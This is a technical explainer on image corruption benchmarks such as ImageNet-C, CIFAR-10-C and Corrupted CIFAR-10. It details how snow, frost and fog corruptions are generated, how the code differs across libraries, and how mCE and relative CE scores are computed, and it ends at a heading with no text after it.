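# Snow, frost, fog and other image corruptions as robustness tests and as artificial biases

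## Two uses of the same image corruptions

An image corruption is a defect, such as snow, frost, fog, noise or blur, that a program adds to an ordinary photograph. The procedure is fixed and does not depend on the model that will process the picture. Computer vision researchers use these corruptions in two ways. In a robustness test, they corrupt the test photographs and measure how far a model's accuracy falls. In a bias test, they corrupt the training photographs so that each kind of object nearly always appears with one particular defect, then check whether the model learned to recognize the object or the defect.

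### Classifiers and their test images

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list of classes. The classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple numerical units with adjustable weights. The last layer typically gives a probability for every class, and the most probable class is the prediction (Dodge and Karam, 2016, *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*). During training, an algorithm runs labelled pictures through the network, compares the output with the labels, and changes the weights to reduce the mismatch.

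Researchers measure accuracy by running the trained network on pictures outside its training set and counting how many predictions match the label. Top-1 error is the share of predictions that are wrong. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) also uses top-5 error, which counts a picture as wrong only if the true class is missing from the network's five most probable ones. A model's clean error is its top-1 error on uncorrupted test pictures.

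The pictures come from two collections. The first is ImageNet, best known in the version used for an annual contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes this version as photographs from Flickr and other search engines in 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, with one true label per photograph. It has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, with 50 validation images per class. The contest withheld the labels of its official test images, so researchers mostly test on the validation images.

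CIFAR-10 is far smaller than ImageNet. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 5,000 training pictures and 1,000 test pictures. Random guessing is right one time in ten on CIFAR-10 and one time in a thousand on ImageNet, so an accuracy that is poor on CIFAR-10 can be respectable on ImageNet.

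### Corrupting the test images

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) turned the first use, robustness testing, into a standard test. Its dataset, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation photographs, each at five preset strengths, or severities, which gives 75 corrupted versions of every photograph and 3.75 million pictures in total. The network trains on clean photographs, so the frost and blur in the test are new to it.

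The quantity behind the test is corruption robustness, a classifier's average accuracy over corruptions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ its true class, $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of ordinary pictures, $f$ the classifier, and $c$ a corruption from the set $C$. The formula compares the classifier's prediction for each corrupted picture with the true class, then averages over pictures and corruptions. Ideally, each corruption would be weighted by how often it occurs in the world, but nobody has good figures for those frequencies, and ImageNet-C weights its 15 types equally. An ImageNet-C score is therefore an average over a chosen list, and only a loose estimate of how often a model would misclassify pictures from an outdoor camera. Published results usually report mean Corruption Error (mCE), which measures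 a model's errors relative to those of AlexNet, a network from 2012.

Corruption robustness is a classifier's average accuracy under corruptions chosen independently of the model, whereas adversarial robustness is its worst-case accuracy when an attacker chooses the most damaging pixel changes for that classifier, within a small size limit.

In CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's test, a program might add frost to a photograph of a frog that a network labels correctly. The researcher records whether the network still predicts "frog" at each of five severities, then repeats this with the other 14 corruptions. Frost gives no hint of the right answer, since the same frost also covers the cats and the trucks. A wrong prediction means that the frost has either disturbed something the network relied on or hidden the frog. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that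 steer a model's internal representation of an image, leaves out severity 5 because it often obscures the object.

Some corruptions reduce accuracy much more than others. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures with captions, correctly classifies 55.0% of the brightened ImageNet-C pictures but 13.0% of those with Gaussian noise, according to *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026).

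### Tying the corruption to the class

The second use came from a different concern, that networks learn accidental regularities in their training data. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dataset in which boats are the only objects that appear on water. A network can label every boat in that dataset correctly by recognising water.

Their terms are still in use. The target attribute is what the model should predict, here the object. The bias attribute is another property of the picture that correlates with the target in the training data. Formally, a dataset is biased if $H(y\mid a_b)\approx 0$, meaning that knowing the bias attribute $a_b$ leaves almost no uncertainty about the target $y$, and if a model could follow a rule based on $a_b$ instead of the intended rule. A picture is bias-aligned if the unintended rule labels it correctly and bias-conflicting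 if it does not.

Natural biases are awkward to study because somebody has to label the background, the lighting or whatever else the model may have learned to rely on. Corruptions don't need this labelling, since the experimenter applies them and knows which picture has which. Nam and colleagues used this approach to build Corrupted CIFAR-10, which pairs each of the ten classes with a different condition, nearly all of them corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich's collection. The name is easily confused with CIFAR-10-C, in which the corruptions are not tied to the classes.

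In the second test, suppose that the pairing gives frost to frogs and fog to ships, and that the conflict ratio, the share of training pictures that break the pairing, is 1%. Then 4,950 of the 5,000 training frogs appear in frost, and the remaining 50 are spread over the other nine conditions. Every other class contributes five or six pictures in frost, so frogs make up 99% of the roughly 5,000 frosted training pictures. A network that ignored the animal and labelled every frosted picture "frog" would be right on nearly all of them, and its training accuracy would not reveal this shortcut.

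When most frogs in the training set appear in frost and most ships in fog, a frog in frost, a hard case in the robustness test, can't show what a network learned, because the network gets it right whether it recognizes frogs or frost. If the network labels a frog in fog "ship" and a truck in frost "frog", it learned the corruption. Nam and colleagues therefore test on an unbiased test set, in which every class appears equally often with every corruption, and on a conflicting test set, which is the same set without its bias-aligned pictures, those that pair a class with its usual training corruption. With ten classes and ten corruptions, ten of the 100 combinations are aligned, so a network that had learned only the corruption would score 10% on the unbiased set and zero on the conflicting one.

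At a conflict ratio of 1%, a network with ordinary training reached 22.72% on the unbiased test set. The same design reached 80.00% when corruption and class were unrelated in its training data. The link between corruption and class in the first network's training data can explain this gap of 57 points. Some errors in any such test come from pictures that are hard to make out, but that difficulty cannot explain the gap, because both networks had to classify the same kinds of corrupted picture.

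Results from one test therefore do not transfer to the other. In the robustness test, frost is absent from training and unrelated to the class, whereas in the bias test it is present throughout training and is nearly enough for a network to guess the class. A method that succeeds on Corrupted CIFAR-10 has trained on every corruption in the test set, so its success is not evidence that the model would handle an unfamiliar one. A network with an excellent ImageNet-C score may still learn to classify frosted images as frogs if frost predicts that label in its training data.

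### The corruptions and their families

Hendrycks and Dietterich sort their 15 types into four families and add one extra type to each.

| Family | The 15 types of ImageNet-C | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus blur, frosted glass blur, motion blur, zoom blur | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
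| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturate |

Most of the corruptions imitate something that happens to real photographs. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise, a coloured version of salt-and-pepper specks, can come from bit errors. Motion blur appears when the camera moves quickly, and zoom blur when it moves quickly towards the object. Frost imitates ice crystals on a lens or window. Frosted glass blur imitates the view through a frosted pane, so it belongs with the blurs rather than the weather corruptions. Brightness counts as a weather corruption because it varies with daylight. Where possible, the procedures include some randomness, so that each picture gets different fog, for instance.

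The four extra types, speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturate (more or less vivid colour), are meant for tuning. A researcher who tuned a method until it did well on the other 15 would overestimate its robustness. The extra types are also used for other purposes. *SwordBench* counts 19 corruptions where most papers count 15, and the lists for Corrupted CIFAR-10 include all four.

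The average for a corruption family depends on which corruptions are counted in it. *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026) counts brightness as a digital corruption, while the original benchmark counts it as weather. CLIP's accuracy is 32.6% in snow, 30.7% in frost and 37.0% in fog, and its weather average is 38.8% with brightness and 33.4% without it. This 5.4-point difference comes only from the grouping, yet it is larger than the improvement many published methods achieve. Some studies avoid family averages and take one corruption from each family, as *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) does with Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression.

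### From noise studies to a bias benchmark

Researchers knew before ImageNet-C that classifiers do badly on degraded images. Dodge and Karam tested four networks on 10,000 ImageNet validation images, ten from each class, with blur, noise, reduced contrast and two kinds of compression. Compression and reduced contrast had little effect on accuracy until they became extreme, but blur and noise cut it steeply. One network correctly classified a Persian cat in the original image, but misclassified it as a toy poodle after a little blur and as a chow-chow after a little noise. At one heavy noise setting, the networks' average accuracy was under 20%, though people could still easily recognise the images.

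In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) measured human performance. Their observers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. On clean pictures, VGG-16, a standard network of the time, was 89.91% accurate and the observers 80.50%. A modest amount of noise lowered the network's accuracy to 44.02% and the observers' to 75.13%. This experiment had only five observers, one of them an author, so the human figures are rough, but that does not explain a gap of 31 points.

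Each of these studies chose its own defects, strengths and pictures, so their results were hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a fixed dataset partly to prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking". They first described the 15 corruptions in a 2018 preprint, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, along with Icons-50, a dataset for testing classifiers on familiar objects in unfamiliar styles. The 2019 conference paper keeps the corruptions and replaces Icons-50 with ImageNet-P, which measures whether predictions stay stable under a sequence of slight changes. A note on the preprint marks it as superseded, so the 2019 paper is the one to cite.

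Hendrycks and Dietterich found in the preprint that results on corrupted 32-by-32 images did not predict robustness on larger ones. Their 2019 paper nonetheless includes CIFAR-10-C, which has 32-by-32 images, and a year later Nam and colleagues built their biased dataset from images of the same size.

Research on both robustness and bias continues. The 2026 CLIP figures come from the robustness test, in a paper on adapting a model while it is in use. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026), by De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, proposes a method for extracting a less biased subnetwork from an ordinarily trained network. It too sorts training pictures into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting, and it names corruptions among the accidental cues that a face recognition system might rely on.

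## Generating snow, frost and fog

Each weather corruption is a short program that computes new pixel values from those of a clean photograph, some random numbers and, for frost, a stored photograph of ice. It has no information about which objects the picture shows or how far away they are, so the fog is no thicker over a distant hill than over an animal in the foreground.

Hendrycks and Dietterich published their scripts with ImageNet-C, and several libraries have since copied and altered them. The settings in this section come from YAMLE, an open-source machine-learning library that adapts those scripts to pictures of different sizes. A weather-effects module on Hugging Face uses the same values for fog, frost and snow at severities 1 to 3 on large pictures. "Large" means 65 pixels or more across, usually the 224 by 224 pixels of an ImageNet test picture. "Small" means 32 pixels or fewer,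 the size of a CIFAR-10 picture. YAMLE also has settings for 64 pixels, which mostly fall between the two.

In the examples, every corruption is applied to the same two grey pixels, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. The dark pixel, at 0.2, might belong to a frog, and the light one, at 0.8, to the leaf under it. A classifier has to find the frog's outline from differences in brightness like the 0.6 between these two.

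### Fog

The fog program first maps the fog's thickness at every point using the diamond-square algorithm, a computer graphics method for generating natural-looking terrain. The algorithm produces a height map, a square grid of numbers, and the fog is thickest where the numbers are highest.

For a 224-pixel picture the grid has 256 by 256 points. It starts with one known value, a 0 in the corner. The grid wraps round at its edges, so this one point serves as all four corners. The program then repeats two steps:

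1. In the square step, it finds every square with four known corners and sets the point at the centre to the average of the corners plus a random amount.
2. In the diamond step, it takes every point halfway along a side of those squares and sets it to the average of its four nearest known neighbours, again plus a random amount.

After each round the program halves the spacing between points. A 256-point grid is full after eight rounds and a 32-point grid after five.

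The random amounts shrink from round to round, and the decay parameter $d$ controls how fast. In round $k$, counting from 0, the program draws each amount evenly from the range $-r_k$ to $r_k$, where

$$r_k=\left(\frac{100}{d^{\,k}}\right)^2$$

The range therefore shrinks by a factor of $d^2$ per round. With $d=2$, the range in the last of eight rounds is 1/16,384 of the range in the first, and the map consists of a few broad banks of fog with smooth slopes. With $d=1.4$ it is still 1/111 of the first, which leaves visible patches at much smaller scales. A lower $d$ thus means rougher fog. At the end the program subtracts the lowest value in the map from every point and divides by the highest, so the map $m$ runs from 0 to 1. (A comment in the code gives the range as 0 to 255, which is wrong.)

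To lay the fog over the picture, the program adds the map to every pixel and then scales the result down:

$$x'=(x+c\,m)\,\frac{M}{M+c}$$

Here $x$ is the old pixel value, $x'$ is the new one, $c$ is the thickness of the fog and $M$ is the brightest value in the clean picture. If the picture contains a fully white pixel, $M$ is 1 and the formula becomes a weighted average, with weight $1/(1+c)$ on the picture and $c/(1+c)$ on the fog map.

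At severity 5 on a large picture, $c$ is 3, so the picture gets a quarter of the weight. Under a fog value of 0.6, the dark pixel becomes $(0.2+1.8)/4=0.50$ and the light one $(0.8+1.8)/4=0.65$. The gap between frog and leaf shrinks from 0.6 to 0.15. The fog also creates differences that were not in the picture. Two pixels that were both 0.5 become 0.35 and 0.80 under fog values of 0.3 and 0.9, a gap three times as large as the one remaining between frog and leaf.

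| Severity | Large: $c$ | Large: $d$ | Large: contrast left | Small: $c$ | Small: $d$ | Small: contrast left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 40% | 0.2 | 3 | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 33% | 0.5 | 3 | 67% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 29% | 0.75 | 2.5 | 57% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 29% | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 1.4 | 25% | 1.5 | 1.75 | 40% |

"Contrast left" is $1/(1+c)$, the fraction of the difference between two pixel values that remains when both pixels lie under equally thick fog and $M$ is 1. On large images, severity 4 fog is as thick as severity 3 fog and differs only in its rougher texture, so a model whose accuracy drops between the two is reacting to that texture.

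The term $M$ keeps the output in range, since no pixel can end up brighter than the brightest pixel of the clean picture. It also makes dark photographs lose more contrast. If the brightest pixel is 0.5, severity 5 leaves 14% of the contrast instead of 25%. Thin fog also darkens the picture. Where the map is 0, the light pixel of 0.8 drops to 0.2 at severity 5. Because the program adds the same map value to the red, green and blue channels, the fog is always grey, and colours fade by the same fraction as contrast.

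### Frost

The frost program does not simulate ice. It picks one of a few stored photographs of frost, cuts out a piece the size of the picture from a random position, and mixes the two:

$$x'=\min(1,\;a\,x+b\,f)$$

where $f$ is the frost pixel, $a$ the weight of the picture and $b$ the weight of the frost.

| Severity | Large: $a$ | Large: $b$ | Small: $a$ | Small: $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
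| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

At severity 5 on a large picture, a frost pixel of value 0.6 changes the dark pixel to $0.12+0.45=0.57$ and the light one to $0.48+0.45=0.93$. The gap between them is 0.36, more than twice the gap fog leaves at the same severity.

The two weights always add up to more than 1, so frost brightens the picture and turns its lighter parts pure white. At severity 5, a bright ice crystal with a value of 0.9 turns every pixel above about 0.54 white, erasing any detail in that range. In the dark spaces between crystals, the picture keeps 60% of its contrast. How badly frost hides an object therefore depends on where the crystals fall.

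Severity depends mostly on the weight given to the picture. From severity 3 to 4, the picture's weight falls while the frost weight stays the same at both image sizes.

To keep the crystals small in small pictures, the program shrinks the frost photograph before cutting a piece from it, to a fifth of its size for a 32-pixel piece and to 0.3 of its size for a 64-pixel piece. These pieces cover areas 160 and about 213 pixels wide in the original photograph, close to the 224-pixel width that the program cuts from the full-size version for a large picture. Without this step, a CIFAR-10 picture would show only part of a crystal or two.

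YAMLE's code lists six frost photographs but picks one with `randint(5)`, which returns only 0 to 4, so it never uses the sixth. The file's header gives YAMLE's changes to Hendrycks and Dietterich's scripts as variable picture sizes, the removal of an adversarial attack and a new motion blur. The `randint(5)` line is not among them, so the original scripts probably contain it too. The uncertainty library Torch Uncertainty ships five frost photographs, according to its *Source code for torch_uncertainty.datasets.frost*, whereas the Hugging Face module draws from all six.

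Frost varies much less than fog, whether it uses five photographs or six. With five, about 2,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures share each photograph, though with different crops. If a researcher regenerates frost with a library that uses all six, about one picture in six will have ice from a photograph that may be absent from the published dataset.

### Snow

Snow takes the most steps and has seven parameters. The program builds a layer of flakes, whitens the picture and adds the flakes to it:

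1. It draws a random number for every pixel from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The layer has one channel, so the flakes are white or grey.
2. It cuts out the middle of this layer and enlarges it by the zoom factor $z$, which turns single-pixel grains into larger flakes.
3. It sets every value below a threshold $t$ to 0 and caps the rest at 1. Only the brightest grains remain.
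4. It applies motion blur with radius $r$ and spread $q$, at an angle drawn evenly between −135 and −45 degrees. This stretches each flake into a streak.
5. It mixes the photograph with a whitened copy of itself, using a weight $w$ for the original.
6. It adds the flake layer, then adds the same layer again after turning it through 180 degrees, and cuts off any value above 1.

The last two steps amount to

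$$x_w=w\,x+(1-w)\max(x,\;1.5\,g+0.5)$$

$$x'=\min(1,\;x_w+S+S_{180})$$

where $g$ is the grey value of the pixel, $S$ the blurred flake layer and $S_{180}$ its rotated copy.

| Size and severity | $\mu$ | $\sigma$ | Zoom $z$ | Threshold $t$ | Blur radius $r$ | Blur spread $q$ | Picture weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Large, 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 0.7 |
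| Large, 3 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.9 | 12 | 8 | 0.7 |
| Large, 4 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 12 | 8 | 0.65 |
| Large, 5 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.85 | 12 | 12 | 0.55 |
| Small, 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 8 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Small, 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 0.9 |
| Small, 3 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 1.75 | 0.55 | 10 | 4 | 0.9 |
| Small, 4 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 2.25 | 0.6 | 12 | 6 | 0.85 |
| Small, 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.25 | 0.65 | 14 | 12 | 0.8 |

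The zoom and threshold columns both rise and fall as severity increases. On large pictures the flakes are biggest at severity 4, where the zoom is 4.5, and about half that size at severity 5. Between severities 2 and 3 the threshold jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 while the mean rises from 0.2 to 0.55, and the two changes nearly cancel. Under the normal distribution, about 9% of grains are above the threshold before the enlargement at severity 1, 16% at severity 2, 12% at severity 3 and 16% at severities 4 and 5. The enlargement averages neighbouring values, which lowers these shares. By this measure severity 3 has fewer flakes than severity 2, though they are twice as large and have longer streaks.

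Among the other five settings, the mean, standard deviation, blur radius and blur spread never decrease as severity rises, and the weight on the picture never increases. Stronger blur makes the streaks longer, and a lower weight makes the photograph paler. The severity levels from 1 to 5 reflect a judgement about how the resulting image looks overall and do not measure a single quantity such as snowfall per hour.

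At severity 5, the whitening step changes a grey pixel of value $x$ to $1.225\,x+0.225$. The dark pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.47. The light pixel of 0.8 would become 1.205, so the program cuts it to 1. Every grey pixel above about 0.63 turns white before the flakes are added. If each of the two copies of the snow layer then adds 0.1, a fairly typical amount at this severity, the dark pixel rises to 0.67, the light one stays at 1, and the gap between them is 0.33.

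Whitening affects colour differently because the whitened copy is the same in all three channels, except for very vivid colours. Differences between channels therefore shrink to the fraction $w$ of their original size. At severity 5, before flakes are added, a red pixel of (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) becomes about (0.92, 0.59, 0.59), so the gap between its red channel and the other two falls from 0.6 to 0.33.

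Adding a copy of the flakes rotated by 180 degrees doubles their number without another random draw. The rotation leaves the direction of the streaks unchanged, so both copies look like snow in the same wind. But unlike real snowfall, the resulting flake layer is symmetrical about the centre of the picture, so each streak in the top left corner has a matching streak in the bottom right.

### Brightness and spatter

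Brightness, the fourth weather corruption of ImageNet-C, has no randomness and only one parameter. The program converts the picture to hue, saturation and value, where value is the strength of the pixel's strongest colour channel. It adds a constant to the value, caps the result at 1 and converts the picture back. At the five severities, the constant is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on large pictures, and 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.3 on small ones. At severity 5 on a large picture, a dark pixel with a value of 0.2 rises to 0.7, while every pixel with a value above 0.5 is capped at 1. Bright areas therefore lose detail but shadows keep it, which helps to explain why most classifiers find brightness much easier than the other weather types.

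Spatter, the extra weather type, changes partway up the severity scale. At severities 1 to 3 it imitates water. The program blurs a layer of random noise, keeps the highest values as droplets, finds their edges and shades them, and adds pale turquoise in proportion to the droplets' thickness. At severity 1 on a large picture, the thickest part of a droplet adds about 0.41 to red and 0.56 to green and blue, so the dark pixel becomes (0.61, 0.76, 0.76).

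At severities 4 and 5, spatter imitates mud. The program makes a mask from the same kind of noise and replaces the picture with dark brown wherever the mask is strong. Under solid mud, the dark and light pixels both become (0.25, 0.16, 0.08), so the gap between them is 0. Outside the blots, the picture is unchanged. A plot of accuracy against spatter severity therefore combines two different corruptions, one that mostly brightens the picture and one that covers parts of it. Someone who tunes a method on spatter should look at severities 1–3 and 4–5 separately.

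### What changes from one picture to the next

The program generates a new random height map for the fog in each picture. It also randomly chooses the frost photograph and where to crop it, the snow's flake layer and wind angle, and the spatter's droplets. The settings in the tables stay fixed, so two pictures at the same severity have equally thick fog, but in different places.

Because these draws are random, a program that corrupts one photograph of a frog at five severities produces five unrelated patterns, and the picture can be easier to recognize at severity 4 than at severity 3 because a crystal missed the frog's head. These differences average out over thousands of pictures but can distort a comparison on a single one. The corruption functions in the image library imgaug accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws. Using the same seed at every severity should give the same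 photograph of ice and the same crop, with only the weights changing.

Two researchers who run the code on their own machines will test on different pictures. *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the original repository's README, strongly recommends using the stored files instead of corrupting images in memory, so that every model is tested on the same pictures.

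### Why small pictures have their own settings

A 224×224 picture has 49 times as many pixels as a 32×32 picture, and an eye that spans 14 pixels in the large picture spans two in the small one. In a large picture, a network can recover a faint edge by combining evidence along its length, or recognize a frog from a foot if ice covers the head. A small picture has little of this redundancy, so corruption settings designed for large images would make many CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognizable even at low severities.

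The small settings therefore leave more of the picture intact. The table below gives the remaining gap between the two grey pixels at severity 5, with the same fog and frost value of 0.6 and the same 0.2 of added snow.

| Corruption at severity 5 | Gap on a large picture | Gap on a small picture |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Frost | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Snow | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Brightness | 0.30 | 0.50 |

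Fog of thickness 1.5 is severity 5 on a CIFAR-10 picture and severity 1 on an ImageNet picture. Similarly, a picture weight of 0.8 in the snow corruption is the most extreme setting for small pictures and the mildest for large ones. Because each picture size has its own severity scale, a model's accuracy at severity 5 of CIFAR-10-C is a poor guide to its accuracy at severity 5 of ImageNet-C.

Small pictures generally get gentler corruption than large ones, but snow's motion blur at severity 5 is longer on them, at 29 pixels against 25. A streak can therefore cross nearly all of a 32-pixel image. Blur of that length spreads a single bright grain so thinly that it raises no pixel by more than about 0.04. The network receives an image covered by a pale, streaky veil in which few people would pick out individual flakes.

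### Which code to run

Researchers who only want to score a model on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 can download the corrupted pictures instead of generating them. *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) has one file per corruption, which contains the 10,000 test pictures at each severity from 1 to 5, in that order. Picture $i$ at severity $s$ is at position $10{,}000\,(s-1)+i$, counting from 0. The ImageNet-C pictures are lightly compressed JPEGs, as Hendrycks and Dietterich point out, so the downloaded snow pictures have faint compression damage that snow generated in memory lacks.

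The stored files include only test and validation pictures. Anyone who needs corrupted training pictures, for example to build a biased dataset, has to generate them, and the choice of code then matters.

The Python package closest to the original scripts is imagenet-c. Its PyPI page, *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, describes a single function that takes an image, a severity and the name or number of one of 19 corruptions. The function accepts only 224-by-224-pixel colour images, so it suits ImageNet, but CIFAR-10 images must be enlarged first.

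The package imagecorruptions removes that limit. According to its description on PyPI, it extends the original functions to greyscale pictures and to pictures of any size and shape. It also replaces Wand, a Python interface to the image program ImageMagick that the original needed for motion blur, with blur written in Python. The corruption functions in imgaug are wrappers around this package and require at least 32 pixels in each direction. However, a function can accept a 32-pixel picture without having settings for that size. The glass blur function in imgaug, a faster version of the one in imagecorruptions, contains only the large-image settings. If the same is true of the weather functions in imagecorruptions, severity 1 fog on a CIFAR-10 picture would be as thick as severity 5 in CIFAR-10-C.

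YAMLE includes settings for small pictures, so it suits CIFAR-10, but its fog fails at 224 pixels. It builds the fog map at exactly the size of the picture, and the diamond-square algorithm needs a power of two. The original avoids this by cutting a 224-pixel piece from a 256-pixel map. Frost stops with an error at any size above 64 pixels, and pictures between 33 and 63 pixels have no settings for any of the weather corruptions. A request for severity 0 returns the strongest corruption instead of the clean picture, because the code reads its settings from a list at position severity minus 1, and Python treats position −1 as the last item.

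Dropping Wand also changed the snow. ImageMagick measures the blur angle from the horizontal, so the range of −135 to −45 degrees gives steep streaks, like falling snow. YAMLE's replacement starts with a vertical streak and rotates it through the same angles, which leaves it within 45 degrees of the horizontal, like snow in a strong wind. The change may have little effect on a network, but the images differ from those in the published dataset.

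Seldon's *Source code for alibi_detect.utils.perturbation*, part of a library for detecting unusual data, has functions for fog and brightness but not for snow or frost. Its fog function uses the original formula and lets the user set the thickness and decay. It always generates a 256×256 map and crops a piece the size of the picture from one corner. For a 32×32 picture, the crop covers 1/64 of the map, so the haze is nearly even because the broad banks of fog are larger than the whole picture. Like YAMLE's fog function, it uses the `np.float_` type, which NumPy removed in version 2.0, so both need an older NumPy or a one-word fix.

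The Hugging Face module differs most from the original, even though its settings match. It multiplies the picture and the frost by their weights twice, in consecutive lines of code, which squares the weights. At severity 3, both weights become 0.49 instead of 0.7. Under a frost pixel of 0.6, the light grey pixel comes out at 0.69 instead of the original formula's 0.98, and the whole frosted picture is darker. The module also skips the enlargement step in snow, so its flakes start as single pixels, and it stops at severity 3.

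Plain white and plain black pictures can be used to check the code in a few minutes. When both are run through the fog function at severity 5 with the same seed, the white picture, with $M=1$, should end up between 0.25 and 1. The black one should stay black, because its brightest pixel is 0 and the formula multiplies everything by that value. For frost, a black picture shows only the ice, whose brightest point cannot exceed $b$, which is 0.75 at severity 5 on a large picture and 0.45 on a small one. A brighter or much darker result means that the code uses different weights from the published ones.

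## Scoring a model on corrupted images

A model tested on ImageNet-C produces 75 error rates, one for each corruption at each severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich's scoring procedure reduces them to one number:

1. Measure the clean error, $E_{\text{clean}}$, on the uncorrupted photographs.
2. Measure the top-1 error $E_{s,c}$ for each corruption $c$ at each severity $s$ from 1 to 5.
3. For each corruption, add up the five errors and divide by the sum of AlexNet's five errors. The result is the Corruption Error (CE).
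4. Average the 15 Corruption Errors to get the mean Corruption Error (mCE).

If $A_{s,c}$ is AlexNet's error on the same pictures, the last two steps are

$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{E_{1,c}+E_{2,c}+\dots+E_{5,c}}{A_{1,c}+A_{2,c}+\dots+A_{5,c}}\qquad\qquad \text{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\text{CE}_c$$

Papers usually multiply both by 100. AlexNet then scores 100 on every corruption, and a CE of 78 means the model made 78% as many mistakes as AlexNet on that corruption. Researchers don't need to rerun AlexNet, because Hendrycks and Dietterich list its error on each corruption type, averaged over the five severities.

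### ResNet-50 as a worked example

ResNet-50 is a 50-layer network that researchers often use as a baseline. The table gives its published CEs and relative CEs, a second measure explained below. ResNet-50's error rates were calculated by multiplying each CE by AlexNet's error, so they include small rounding errors.

| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 error (%) | ResNet-50 relative CE |
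|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 70.9 | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 73.3 | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 76.6 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 61.5 | 97 |
| Frosted glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 73.5 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 61.3 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 63.8 | 110 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 67.6 | 101 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 62.0 | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 54.1 | 79 |
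| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 32.2 | 62 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 60.6 | 89 |
| Elastic transformation | 64.6 | 85 | 54.9 | 146 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 55.3 | 111 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 77 | 46.7 | 132 |
| Mean | 78.9 | 76.7 | 61.0 | 105.0 |

AlexNet misclassifies 86.7% of the snow images, so ResNet-50's CE of 78 means an error of about 67.6%. The same calculation gives 62.0% for frost and 54.1% for fog. ResNet-50 has its lowest error of the three on fog, which is also where it improves most on AlexNet.

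Part of that improvement has nothing to do with weather. ResNet-50 gets 23.9% of clean pictures wrong and AlexNet 43.5%, so ResNet-50 would beat AlexNet in snow even if snow harmed both networks equally. Relative CE removes this head start by comparing how far each model's error rises above its own clean error:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s}\left(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s}\left(A_{s,c}-A_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

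Here $A_{\text{clean}}$ is AlexNet's clean error. Each clean error belongs inside its sum, so it is subtracted five times. The original paper omits the inner brackets from the formula, but subtracting each clean error only once gives 81 for ResNet-50 in snow instead of the published 101.

Snow raises ResNet-50's error by 43.7 points and AlexNet's by 43.2, for a relative CE of about 101. Frost raises them by 38.1 and 39.2 points, for a relative CE of 97, and fog by 30.2 and 38.4 points, for a relative CE of 79. ResNet-50 therefore loses about as much accuracy as AlexNet in snow, and only in fog does it lose clearly less.

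### Why mCE improved and relative mCE did not

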